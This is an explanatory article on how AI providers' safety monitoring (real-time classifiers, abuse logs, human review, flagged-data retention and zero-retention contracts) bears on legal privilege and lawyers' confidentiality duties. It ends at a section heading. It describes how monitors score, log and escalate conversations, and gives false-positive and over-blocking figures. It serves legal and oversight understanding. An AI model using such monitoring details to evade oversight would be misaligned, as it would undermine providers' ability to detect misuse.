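# Safety monitoring of AI conversations, legal privilege and professional confidentiality

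## Privilege, work product and the duty of confidentiality

In safety monitoring, software or people look for misuse or danger in what users type into an AI system and what the system writes back. The companies that run the large chatbots all do some of it. Typically, a classifier (a model that scores text for a kind of harm) flags any conversation that scores above a set threshold. The provider's employees or contractors may then read the flagged conversation, which is called human review.

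Lawyers, their clients, doctors and accountants use the same systems, and much of what they type has legal protection that depends, wholly or in part, on its staying confidential. American courts have only begun to decide whether it stays confidential when the provider can scan it, store it and show it to staff. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), a law firm's running list, opens with two federal rulings from 10 February 2026. The first shielded a litigant's use of ChatGPT from the opposing party, and the second gave prosecutors a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot.

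Providers monitor conversations because people can use models to plan attacks or commit fraud. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy risks in language models, reviewed the main companies' published policies. Anthropic's classifiers looked for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, violence and other breaches of its usage rules. Google's terms covered the detection of fraud, abuse, security risks and technical faults. Under that year's terms, a flagged conversation could also be kept well past the ordinary deletion date. The two researchers object that the companies' criteria are opaque, which means that a lawyer cannot easily tell beforehand which prompt will trigger a classifier.

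American law protects a client's secrets through attorney-client privilege, work-product protection and the lawyer's duty of confidentiality. Privilege and work-product protection are grounds for refusing a demand for evidence. The duty of confidentiality is a rule of professional conduct that binds the lawyer whether or not anyone goes to court.

### Attorney-client privilege

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, the chatbot ruling that favored the prosecutors, Judge Rakoff (2026) took the elements of attorney-client privilege from an earlier appeals-court decision. The privilege protects a communication only if it is between a client and his or her lawyer, is intended to be and in fact kept confidential, and is made to get or give legal advice. Courts also read the privilege narrowly, since each successful claim takes relevant evidence out of the case. The preamble to the profession's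 model rules, reprinted in American Inns of Court's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, gives the usual justification for accepting that loss, which is that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to heed the law, when they know the conversation will be private.

The privilege protects communications but does not protect the underlying facts. If a driver tells her lawyer that she was looking at her phone when she hit a cyclist, the cyclist's lawyer may not ask what she told her lawyer, but may ask whether she was looking at her phone. Litigants confuse the two. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who sought the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. She cited the Supreme Court's remark that the privilege does not extend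 to facts, but it did not help her, because a lawyer's record of what people told him is distinct from the events they described.

An ordinary document does not become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer. Rakoff wrote that such documents are not "alchemically changed" by the handover. If an opponent could have demanded a ledger from the client, the opponent can also demand it from the lawyer. The privilege does not cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a future crime or fraud, though it covers a client's account of a past one.

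Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501 (University of Iowa, *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*), federal judges develop privilege case by case as common law, but they apply the state's privilege law in civil suits governed by state law. Because no single statute sets out all the rules, two courts can reach different results on the same chat log even if both read the rule correctly.

### Work-product protection

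Work-product protection covers preparation for a lawsuit and does not require a communication, so a memo that a lawyer writes and shows to nobody qualifies. In federal civil cases, *Rules of Civil Procedure Rule 26(b)(3)* ordinarily bars a party from obtaining documents and tangible things that the other side or its representative prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. Representatives include consultants, insurers and agents as well as lawyers. Whittamore-Mantzios (2010), in *Work Product Doctrine for Non-Attorney Produced Documents*, concluded that papers by non-lawyers can therefore qualify, with the burden of proof on whoever claims the protection.

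Work-product protection is weaker than privilege in that an opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship, for instance where a witness has died and only the lawyer's interview notes remain. Courts guard a lawyer's opinions and mental impressions more closely than bare factual records. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied both protections to a company lawyer's notes of interviews with employees, which the tax authority had demanded. Privilege covered the notes where they revealed what employees had told counsel, and the rest was work product because it revealed the lawyer's thinking.

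In criminal cases, a separate procedural rule prevents prosecutors from using discovery to obtain papers that the defendant, or the defendant's lawyer or agent, made during the defence. Courts disagree about how much protection people can claim for papers they prepared without a lawyer's instruction. Judge Rakoff limited the work product doctrine to material that counsel prepared or requested, but other federal judges on the Crowell & Moring list have read the civil rule to cover parties who represented themselves.

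### The duty of confidentiality

Lawyers' ethics rules come from the states, most of which have adapted a template by the American Bar Association (ABA). The first paragraph of the template's confidentiality rule, Model Rule 1.6, which Missouri Courts' *Confidentiality of Information* (1985) follows closely, forbids a lawyer to disclose anything connected with a client's case without that client's informed consent, unless the lawyer has implied permission because the work requires it or an exception in paragraph (b) applies. Those exceptions allow but do not require a lawyer to disclose information, within limits, to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, to get advice about complying with the ethics rules, to defend against accusations over the representation, to obey other law or a court order, and to check for conflicts of interest when changing firms. They also cover some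 client crimes and frauds.

The duty of confidentiality is far broader than privilege. It covers everything the lawyer learns about the matter from any source, including, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*, information that is generally known or in a public record. It begins when a lawyer agrees to consider taking the case and continues after the relationship ends. It also covers indirect disclosure. The comments to the rule, in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, allow a lawyer to discuss a problem as a hypothetical only if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out who the client is. A lawyer who removes names from a prompt is relying on much the same idea, that the client can't be identified from what remains.

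Paragraph (c) matters most for technology. The American Bar Association text requires a lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" against two things: letting client information out, whether by accident or without permission, and letting people who have no right to it get in. The comments list what bears on reasonableness:

- how sensitive the information is;
- how likely disclosure is without further safeguards;
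- what those safeguards would cost, and how hard they are to put in place;
- how far they would get in the way of representing the client, for example by making software too awkward to use.

Paragraph (c) sets a standard of care, so a lawyer who makes reasonable efforts does not violate it even if a thief obtains client information. A client can require stricter measures or give informed consent to less strict ones.

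Some states depart from the template. Minnesota forbids only "knowingly" revealing information, and it lets a lawyer disclose unprivileged matters that the client has not asked to keep secret if the lawyer reasonably believes disclosure would not embarrass or harm the client. In every state, the penalty for a breach is professional discipline, and a breach does not by itself give an opponent the right to see anything.

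### Who holds each protection, and how people lose it

The privilege belongs to the client. A lawyer should claim it on the client's behalf when a court or agency demands the file, but cannot waive it without the client's consent. Both the lawyer and the client can usually claim work product protection. The duty of confidentiality is an obligation on the lawyer, and the client can release the lawyer from it.

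Waiver is the loss of a protection through the holder's own conduct, most often by disclosing the material. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat*, a law firm's note for clients, describes the common ways clients waive privilege. A client may repeat a lawyer's advice to a friend, forward the e-mail containing it, or write to the lawyer over a channel that others monitor, such as an employer's mail system. A client may also argue in court that it followed its lawyer's advice, which opens that advice to inspection.

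Work product protection survives many disclosures that would waive attorney-client privilege. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the February ruling in the litigant's favor, the Michigan federal court held that this protection is waived only by disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to put the material in an adversary's hands. Under that test, a trial memo stays protected as work product when shown to a trusted friend, even though showing it can end the privilege in any legal advice it quotes. An AI provider is outside the lawyer-client relationship but is seldom an adversary, so whether a court applies the test for privilege or for work product can decide a case.

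Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) preserves attorney-client privilege and work-product protection after an inadvertent disclosure if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. The rule covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. A lawyer who sends the wrong file to opposing counsel during a federal lawsuit can invoke it, but a court would have to apply the general law of waiver to an upload to a private AI company.

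Because the lawyer owes the duty of confidentiality and the client holds the privilege, a lawyer can breach the duty without the client losing the privilege, and vice versa. A lawyer who talks about a client's bankruptcy at a dinner party breaches Rule 1.6 even if every detail is in the public court file and there is no privilege to lose. A lawyer who publishes a client's confession without permission also breaches the rule, but the client keeps the privilege because they didn't consent. A client who does consent can lose it. LexPlug's *In re Von Bulow* summarises a case in which the lawyer Alan Dershowitz wrote a book about defending Claus von Bulow, who had been prosecuted for allegedly putting his wife into a coma with insulin. Because von Bulow knew of the book and encouraged it, the appeals court treated its publication as his waiver, but only for the conversations the book disclosed.

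With chatbots, the more common problem is probably that privilege is lost without any breach of professional duty, since clients have no such duty to keep their own secrets. Bradley Heppner, the defendant in Rakoff's case, had typed information from his lawyers into Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His lawyers had revealed nothing, but Rakoff held that even if some of the information had been privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it.

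A lawyer may take reasonable care and still use a channel that a judge later finds was not private. Under the comments to Rule 1.6, that lawyer would not have violated paragraph (c), but the comments do not bind the judge who decides whether the communication remains privileged.

### Three kinds of user

How these rules apply to a chatbot depends on who uses it and at whose request. A lawyer may use it for a client, a client may use it at a lawyer's request, or a person may use it without a lawyer's involvement.

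When a lawyer enters client information into an AI tool, the privilege usually exists already, and the dispute is about waiver. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in Bloomberg Law's *No, Generative AI Didn't Just Kill the Attorney-Client Privilege* (2025) that entering such information into an outside company's tool does not automatically waive the privilege. He wrote that courts and legislators faced the same worry over e-mail and cloud storage, and that the privilege is lost only if the lawyer fails to take reasonable precautions. The analogy is good, but none of the four rulings on the Crowell & Moring list, which runs to October 2026, concerned a lawyer's own prompts. Rule 1.6 applies in full, however a court would rule on waiver.

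The precedent for a client who follows a lawyer's instructions is *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals-court decision that extended the privilege to an accountant who had turned a client's financial records into a form the lawyer could use to give advice. Rakoff remarked that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have worked like such an agent, but he did not have to decide the point. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* read the remark as leaving room for a privilege claim if the lawyer actively directs the work and the exchanges stay confidential. Monitoring bears directly on whether they stay confidential.

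A person who uses a chatbot alone has the weakest claim to protection. Perlin compared a chatbot prompt to a diary entry, which is not privileged because no lawyer receives it, however secure the tool. That slightly overstates the rule, because notes that a client writes in order to take them to a lawyer can be privileged. Rakoff acknowledged this but found that Heppner's notes were not comparable because he had given them to Claude first. Work product protection may still apply, as in *Warner*, where the court protected the ChatGPT materials of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. But no lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers the exchange, because no lawyer is involved.

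### A flagged conversation

In a hypothetical case that involves all of these rules, a defence lawyer represents a client accused of breaking into a company's computer network. Agents seized the client's laptop, and the prosecution has given the defence a copy of a program found on it. The client has told the lawyer in a private meeting who wrote the program, what it was for and what happened on the night of the break-in.

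The lawyer types that account into an AI model, pastes in the code and asks whether the program could have done what the indictment alleges. The code contains routines for stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. The provider's classifier for computer misuse scores the prompt above its threshold and flags the conversation, which contains the client's story, the seized code, the lawyer's questions and the model's answer. The lawyer does not intend to run the program, but the classifier cannot check who typed the prompt or why.

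## What happens to a conversation when a provider monitors it

A classifier scores the defence lawyer's prompt, including the seized program, while the provider is still handling the request. The provider may then store the conversation, compare it with other requests from the same account, show it to an employee, keep it longer than usual and restrict the account. What the provider does depends mostly on the contract that covers the account and, since June 2026, on which model the lawyer chose.

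### Scoring during the request

In Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for running models from OpenAI and other developers, classifiers check prompts and answers in real time for set categories of harm. They give each finding a severity level, and a filter acts on text above the configured threshold. No person is involved at this stage, and the classifiers keep no copy of the text.

The classifier often scores other material along with what the user typed. For its Fable models, Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results, saved memory and material from connected services. A lawyer who attaches a folder of evidence can therefore trigger a block with a document somebody else wrote. A blocked request may then go to a less capable Claude model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that two days after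 Fable 5 came out, the company agreed to notify people when it rejects or downgrades a request.

The provider's software also scores a lawyer's prompts under zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store a business customer's prompts and answers after processing them and so has no copy to read later. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its current ZDR option affects only the retention and review of stored data, and real-time classifiers still run on all traffic.

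### Logging

By default, OpenAI logs use of its API, which a law firm's own software would use to call the models, and keeps these "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days. They may contain the prompt, the answer and data derived from them, such as classifier scores. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or another person from harm. A lawyer's prompt could be in these logs even if no classifier flagged it.

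The chat history holds the main copy of a conversation in a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that chats stay there until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has security or legal reasons to keep them. Temporary chats never enter the history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

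Google Cloud logs fewer prompts for most of Google's own models but can keep them longer. It stores a prompt for abuse monitoring only if a classifier detects suspicious activity that needs investigation, and then for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms are exempt by default, so two law firms could send the same prompt to the same model and only one would have it logged. Google does not encrypt these logs with customer-managed keys, so a firm that encrypts its other cloud data with its own keys can't use them to protect the logs.

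Abuse logs are separate from application state, OpenAI's term for the copies a product stores in order to work. Approved API customers can get a control called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their text out of the abuse logs. But one of the main API functions still saves responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns that off. ZDR keeps text out of the abuse logs and also turns off this storage. A firm with only Modified Abuse Monitoring could easily believe, wrongly, that OpenAI holds no copy of its work.

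### Analysis across requests

A single prompt about stealing passwords may come from a defence lawyer, a student or a thief, so providers also look for patterns. Microsoft's system calculates a score based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is rising and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated attempts to get around the safeguards raise the score.

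Frequency is one of the things the system measures, which is awkward for a lawyer on a long case. Someone who spends three weeks on one piece of malicious software will send many similar prompts. However, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) points out that wider context also helps to tell legitimate activity from misuse. An earlier message about the indictment might show at once that the lawyer's work is legitimate. But to use that message, the provider's software needs access to more of the client's confidences.

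### Human review

Once Microsoft's software has flagged a conversation or a pattern, another AI model may review a sample of the text. People review it when the automated review's confidence is too low or the automated review is unavailable. According to Microsoft, authorised employees then use secured workstations to retrieve individual requests, with temporary permission from a manager. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there. The system stores text for human review but not for automated review.

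Staff can read consumer conversations for more reasons. OpenAI allows a limited number of employees and outside contractors to view them to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. OpenAI logs all of this access. It asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

Under a March 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers, some from other companies, read conversations with the consumer version of Gemini, Google's chatbot, to improve the product. They can therefore read conversations that haven't been flagged for safety. Google first disconnects each conversation from the user's account, but this does little to protect a client named in the text. Google can keep reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.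 An automated check by Terms.Law found the three-year period still in force in June 2026.

Business terms put tighter limits on human review. In ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Usercentrics, authorised OpenAI employees may open conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover conversations with the user's explicit permission, or where the law requires it. For the API, they may also open them to investigate abuse, and contractors may sometimes have access. Google promises customers of Workspace, its office software, that nobody outside their organisation will review their Gemini content without permission.

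### Longer storage and action against the account

Anthropic ordinarily deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same periods for consumers. If flagged, the client's account of the break-in could remain on Anthropic's systems about 24 times as long as an ordinary API request. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also allows the company to use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team.

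If Microsoft confirms abuse, it e-mails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access, but severe or repeated abuse can lead to immediate suspension. Google and Amazon may also ask for an explanation. Such a request is difficult for a lawyer, because explaining that the prompts concern a client charged with breaking into a network would reveal client information that Rule 1.6 protects. A provider can also report a user to the police.

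Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. In the second half it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, so roughly 3% of appeals succeeded. This rate is a poor guide to how often Anthropic wrongly suspects professionals, because the totals cover every ground for a ban, including use from unsupported countries, and many people whose accounts Anthropic closed by mistake may never have appealed.

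### Contracts that limit storage

Microsoft calls its version of ZDR modified abuse monitoring. It is open to eligible customers who handle highly confidential data, or who conclude that they have no right to let Microsoft store and read their prompts. The second condition fits many law firms. Once Microsoft approves a customer, it stops storing text for abuse monitoring and stops human review. Automated review can continue as each request comes in, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again. Customers can confirm that storage is off by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting reads "false".

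OpenAI's ZDR also needs approval and excludes some functions, such as file storage. Even for eligible functions, OpenAI's processors may hold encrypted working data for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. After written notice, OpenAI may also withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. Under this regime, which it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep and read the text that its classifiers flag.

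A firm that buys a model through a cloud company must also check that company's terms. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer's existing ZDR approval from OpenAI does not cover OpenAI's models on Google's platform, so the customer must apply again for each project. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a safer default for firms that have chosen zero retention on Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock blocks these firms' requests to any model that requires storage, so a lawyer who picks such a model gets an error message and no copy is kept.

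ZDR has an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans images and files on arrival. If its classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, whatever retention arrangement the customer has. OpenAI says it does this because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a similar exception. AWS may block the request, store and review the flagged image only to determine what it is, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority.

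On its own services, Anthropic combines classifiers with hash-matching, which compares a fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash-matching can only find copies of those images, while a classifier can also flag a new picture and might mistake a doctor's photograph of a child's injuries for abuse material. OpenAI and AWS apply the exception to images, so a written description of abuse in a witness statement would not trigger it.

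### Anthropic's rule of 9 June 2026

Until June 2026, a firm with zero data retention (ZDR) could use Anthropic's best generally available models without leaving a stored copy. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. It required all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied the rule to organisations that already had ZDR. They could keep ZDR for older models but had to switch on retention to use the new ones. Little changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

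Anthropic's stated reason is that these models are considerably more capable, for both harmful and good purposes, and that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Each prompt in a state-sponsored spying campaign, for instance, may look harmless on its own. Software that scores each request and immediately discards it can't detect a pattern across them.

By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. Human review takes place only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and only a small set of approved reviewers can use it. A tamper-proof log records every access, and reviewers cannot suppress its entries. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. These are real limits, though the words "for example" leave room for review without a flag. The log is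 useful to a client as proof that someone read a conversation, but only after the fact.

There is a strong case for storing text for a while, since nobody can compare a request with others that have been deleted. That argument gives less support to letting the provider's own staff read the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. It also acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, wanted their own people to do the review, for reasons that included privileged legal material.

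Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. By November 2026 it covered versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, but eligible customers could again get ZDR with the Fable models for internal business applications. AWS gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for this arrangement on its platform. Anthropic intends it as an interim step towards a system that keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a comparable alternative.

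The cloud companies' terms have also changed. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that, at launch, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic. AWS now stores the text itself, uses its own staff for any human review and shares nothing with Anthropic. The position on Google Cloud is less clear. Anthropic says retained data stays there, but Google Cloud still tells customers they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A law firm should get a written answer on whether its data will be shared with Anthropic before it uses either model there for client work.

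### Current terms compared

The table gives the terms in force in late 2026, except that the Gemini app's 18-month default comes from the 2025 notice. The Microsoft and AWS entries cover only their cloud platforms. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers set a retention period of at least 90 days.

| Type | Service | What the provider stores | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | OpenAI: personal ChatGPT | Chats until deletion, then up to 30 days; longer for security or legal reasons | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement |
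| Consumer | Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max | Chats until deletion, then up to 30 days; flagged text up to 2 years | Possible after a safety flag |
| Consumer | Google: Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity saving off; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Google's and outside reviewers, including for product improvement |
| Business | OpenAI: API | Abuse logs up to 30 days by default | Staff and sometimes contractors, for abuse, support and legal matters |
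| Business | OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | Period set by the customer, at least 90 days | Staff, for incidents, recovery with permission and legal duties |
| Business | Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days; flagged text up to 2 years | Possible after a safety flag |
| Business | Microsoft: Foundry | Flagged samples; no period stated | Authorised employees, where automated review falls short |
| Business | Google Cloud: most Google models | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | Authorised employees; master-agreement customers exempt |
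| Business | AWS: Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff |
| ZDR | OpenAI: API with ZDR | No text after processing, apart from flagged child-abuse images | Only those images |
| ZDR | Anthropic: ZDR | No routine storage; Fable only under the temporary offer | No routine review |
| ZDR | Microsoft: modified abuse monitoring | No text for abuse monitoring | None; automated review may continue |
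| ZDR | Google Cloud: OpenAI models, approved projects | Nothing on disk; a memory cache for up to 24 hours | No abuse log to read |
| ZDR | AWS: Bedrock set to "none" | No text, apart from flagged child-abuse images; models that need storage are unavailable | Only those images |

### How many flagged conversations are legitimate

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent professionals if misuse among them is rare. In an example with invented numbers, professionals send one million requests, of which 100 are misuse. The classifier catches 90% of the misuse, or 90 requests. It also wrongly flags 0.2% of the other 999,900, or about 2,000. About 96% of the flagged conversations are therefore legitimate, and an employee who read them all would go through about 22 innocent conversations for each case of misuse.

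A classifier that caught all 100 cases of misuse would hardly change this, since 95% of the flagged conversations would still be legitimate. Cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.02% would help much more. The employee would then read about 200 legitimate conversations and 90 cases of misuse, so the legitimate share would fall to 69% and far fewer clients would have their affairs read.

A busy user's risk of being wrongly flagged at least once is also higher than 0.2%. If each legitimate request had an independent 0.2% chance of a wrong flag, a lawyer who sent 500 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one. In practice the chances are not independent, because they depend on the subject. A conveyancing lawyer might go years without a flag, while a defence lawyer in computer-crime cases might get one every week.

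*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on classifiers that block dangerous chemistry and similar material, reports how often the classifiers wrongly flagged harmless exam questions. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder test written by specialists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. These results concern chemistry and an older system, so they can't be applied directly to legal work, but they suggest that expert questions are the most likely to be mistaken for dangerous ones.

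Figures from live services are scarcer. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers. Anthropic had deliberately set the biology classifier to block some requests that were very likely benign, and in August it adjusted the classifier to block fewer of them. *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards to Reduce False Refusals* reports that this change reduced false positives by about 85%, but it does not give the starting rate, so readers cannot calculate how many remain.

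All these numbers describe blocked requests, and a block does not necessarily lead to human review. In their monitoring and retention terms, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and AWS don't say what share of flagged conversations employees read, or how often those employees find the flag mistaken. The comments to Rule 1.6 require lawyers to judge how likely disclosure is, but lawyers must do this without the most relevant number. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, so a firm that keeps Microsoft's staff out of its clients' files may also lose the reviewer who would have cleared its account after a mistaken flag.

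## Privilege on channels that someone else can read

Judges who rule on chatbots draw on older disputes over office e-mail, prison telephones, internet providers and file-sharing sites. In each, a third party could read or hear what a client said, and the court had to decide whether it was still confidential.

### Workplace e-mail

The standard test for office e-mail comes from a New York bankruptcy judge, Bernstein (2005), in *In Re Asia Global Crossing, Ltd*. Asia Global, a telecommunications carrier, had gone bankrupt. Five of its senior officers had used its e-mail system to write to their personal lawyer, apparently about disputes with the company. They left the messages on its servers when the bankruptcy trustee told them to lock the offices and leave. The trustee then demanded the messages, arguing that the officers had given up the privilege simply by using the company's system.

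Bernstein found no earlier ruling on the point, so he borrowed from cases about privacy at work. A client has to intend a communication to be confidential, and that intention has to be reasonable in the circumstances. For office e-mail, he judged reasonableness by four questions:

- whether the company bans personal or other objectionable use;
- whether it monitors the employee's computer or e-mail;
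- whether third parties have a right of access to them;
- whether it told the employee about its policies on use and monitoring, or the employee knew of them anyway.

Asia Global could read anything on its own servers, and Bernstein compared sending a message through them to "placing a copy of that message in the company files", but he did not treat this as decisive. Two written policies banned private use and allowed monitoring, but the evidence conflicted on whether they applied at Asia Global or only at a related company, and the officers denied knowing of any such policy. Bernstein therefore refused to rule, as a matter of law, that the officers had lost the privilege. He did reject their claim of privilege over eight e-mail chains, because they had sent those to the company's own bankruptcy lawyer and to one of its consultants.

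Later cases have mostly depended on what the employer's policy said and whether the employee knew of it. eDiscovery Law's *United States v. Nagle* (2010) summarises a criminal case in which a memo on a work laptop stayed privileged even though company policy warned that internet use and e-mail were not private. The company had not banned personal use, nobody showed that it had ever monitored anyone, and nobody testified that the employee knew of the warning. eDiscovery Law also describes *Scott v. Beth Israel*, a 2007 New York case in which a hospital's policy led the court to find that a doctor had not written to his lawyers in confidence.

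Courts also use the test when the company with monitoring rights is not a party to the dispute. WilmerHale's *Avoiding Inadvertent Privilege Waivers in E-Communications* (2020) warns companies about sending privileged papers to an outside director whose own employer can monitor the director's e-mail. An AI provider is in much the same position as that employer.

### Stengart and Holmes

Two state courts reached opposite results within a year of each other. In New Jersey, Marina Stengart used a company laptop to write to her lawyer through her personal, password-protected Yahoo account. She then sued the company, Loving Care, which found copies of the messages on the laptop. According to Littler (2009), an employment law firm, the company's policy reserved the right to "review, audit, intercept, access, and disclose" everything on its systems. The state's supreme court nevertheless upheld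 the privilege in *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency*, a unanimous opinion by Rabner (2010).

Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Supreme Court Rules That Employees Retain Privacy and Privilege* notes that the court found the policy unclear. Jones Day's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Detailed Notice in Employer Electronic Communications Policies* (2010) lists other facts in Stengart's favour. She did not know that the company had the technology to recover her personal e-mail, and each message carried a standard warning that it was privileged. The court also held that even a clear policy could not have entitled the employer to read an employee's privileged messages from a personal account, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Attorney-Client Privilege and Personal Emails Prevail*.

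In *Holmes v. Petrovich Dev. Co.* (Scotland, 2011), Gina Holmes, an executive assistant in California, lost privilege over e-mails she had sent a lawyer from a company computer about suing her employer. The company's handbook banned personal e-mail, compared e-mail to a postcard, and stated that the company could inspect any message at any time. Holmes admitted having read and signed it. Scotland likened her conduct to consulting a lawyer in her employer's conference room, in a loud voice, with the door open.

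Holmes argued that the company did not monitor e-mail in practice. KLDiscovery's *Holmes v. Petrovich Dev. Co* explains that the court considered this immaterial unless the company had told staff something that contradicted the policy. But the court did not think that access by outsiders other than the employer she was planning to sue would always end the privilege. In a passage quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Cyber Privacy Wars*, it said that Holmes would have kept the privilege if she had written from her home computer, even though unknown people involved in delivering or storing the message might have had access to it.

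Both women used computers that their employers had claimed broad rights to inspect. Stengart used a personal account under a vague policy, while Holmes was subject to an explicit ban and had signed a warning.

Oregon's supreme court has since taken a position more favourable to clients. In *Gollersrud v. LPMC, LLC* (James, 2023), a company being sued for fraud demanded e-mails that one of the plaintiffs had exchanged, some with lawyers, through three former employers' systems. Under Oregon's evidence code, the court presumes that a communication made to get legal advice is confidential, and the opponent must prove otherwise. The company had offered no evidence that the employers had monitoring policies, that the plaintiff knew of any, or that anyone had read his messages. The court held that the risk of disclosure alone was not enough to rebut that presumption.

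James also rejected the suggestion that the plaintiff should have used a personal account, because Google and other webmail companies reserve rights over message content too. If reserved access were enough to end privilege, most private e-mail to lawyers would lose it. This is the best argument in these cases for a chatbot user, though it comes from one state's evidence code. *Personal Privileged Email on Employer's System* (Presnell on Privileges, 2024) points out that only days earlier a federal court had found that an employee had no privilege in e-mails to her lawyer on her employer's system.

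### Recorded prison calls

The leading federal decision on recorded calls is Pooler (2011), in *United States v. Rodriguez*, which lawyers usually cite as *United States v. Mejia* after a co-defendant. Rakoff relied on it in *Heppner*. Joel Rodriguez, held in a federal jail on cocaine charges, called his sister and asked her to have their brother tell Rodriguez's lawyer that he wanted to plead guilty before he was indicted. Rodriguez knew the jail was recording the call, and prosecutors used it at trial as evidence that he believed himself guilty.

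The appeals court held that the privilege did not apply. Pooler wrote that the recording amounted to having the prison service, "an unsympathetic third party", present and listening in. She cited a 2003 ruling in which another appeals court reached the same result for inmates who spoke directly to their lawyers on recorded lines.

The reasoning also depended on Rodriguez's alternatives. Prison rules barred staff from monitoring properly arranged calls to a lawyer and from reading or copying properly marked legal mail. Rodriguez could also have told his sister that he had an important message for his lawyer without saying what it was. He did not claim that he had trouble reaching the lawyer directly, so Pooler did not have to decide how the privilege would apply to a prisoner with no private channel. She also left open whether confiding in the sister would by itself have ended the privilege.

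The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (2014) soon cited the ruling in a letter to argue that messages between inmates and their lawyers on the prison e-mail system were not privileged either. But an inmate's writings can still be privileged. New York Legal Ethics' *Prisoner's Notes Protected By Attorney-Client Privilege* describes an earlier decision by the same appeals court, *United States v. DeFonte*, about an inmate's journal. The privilege could cover entries recording her private talks with her lawyer, but not entries about daily life in the prison. The court left room for the trial judge to find that she had been too careless with the journal to claim confidentiality.

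### E-mail providers

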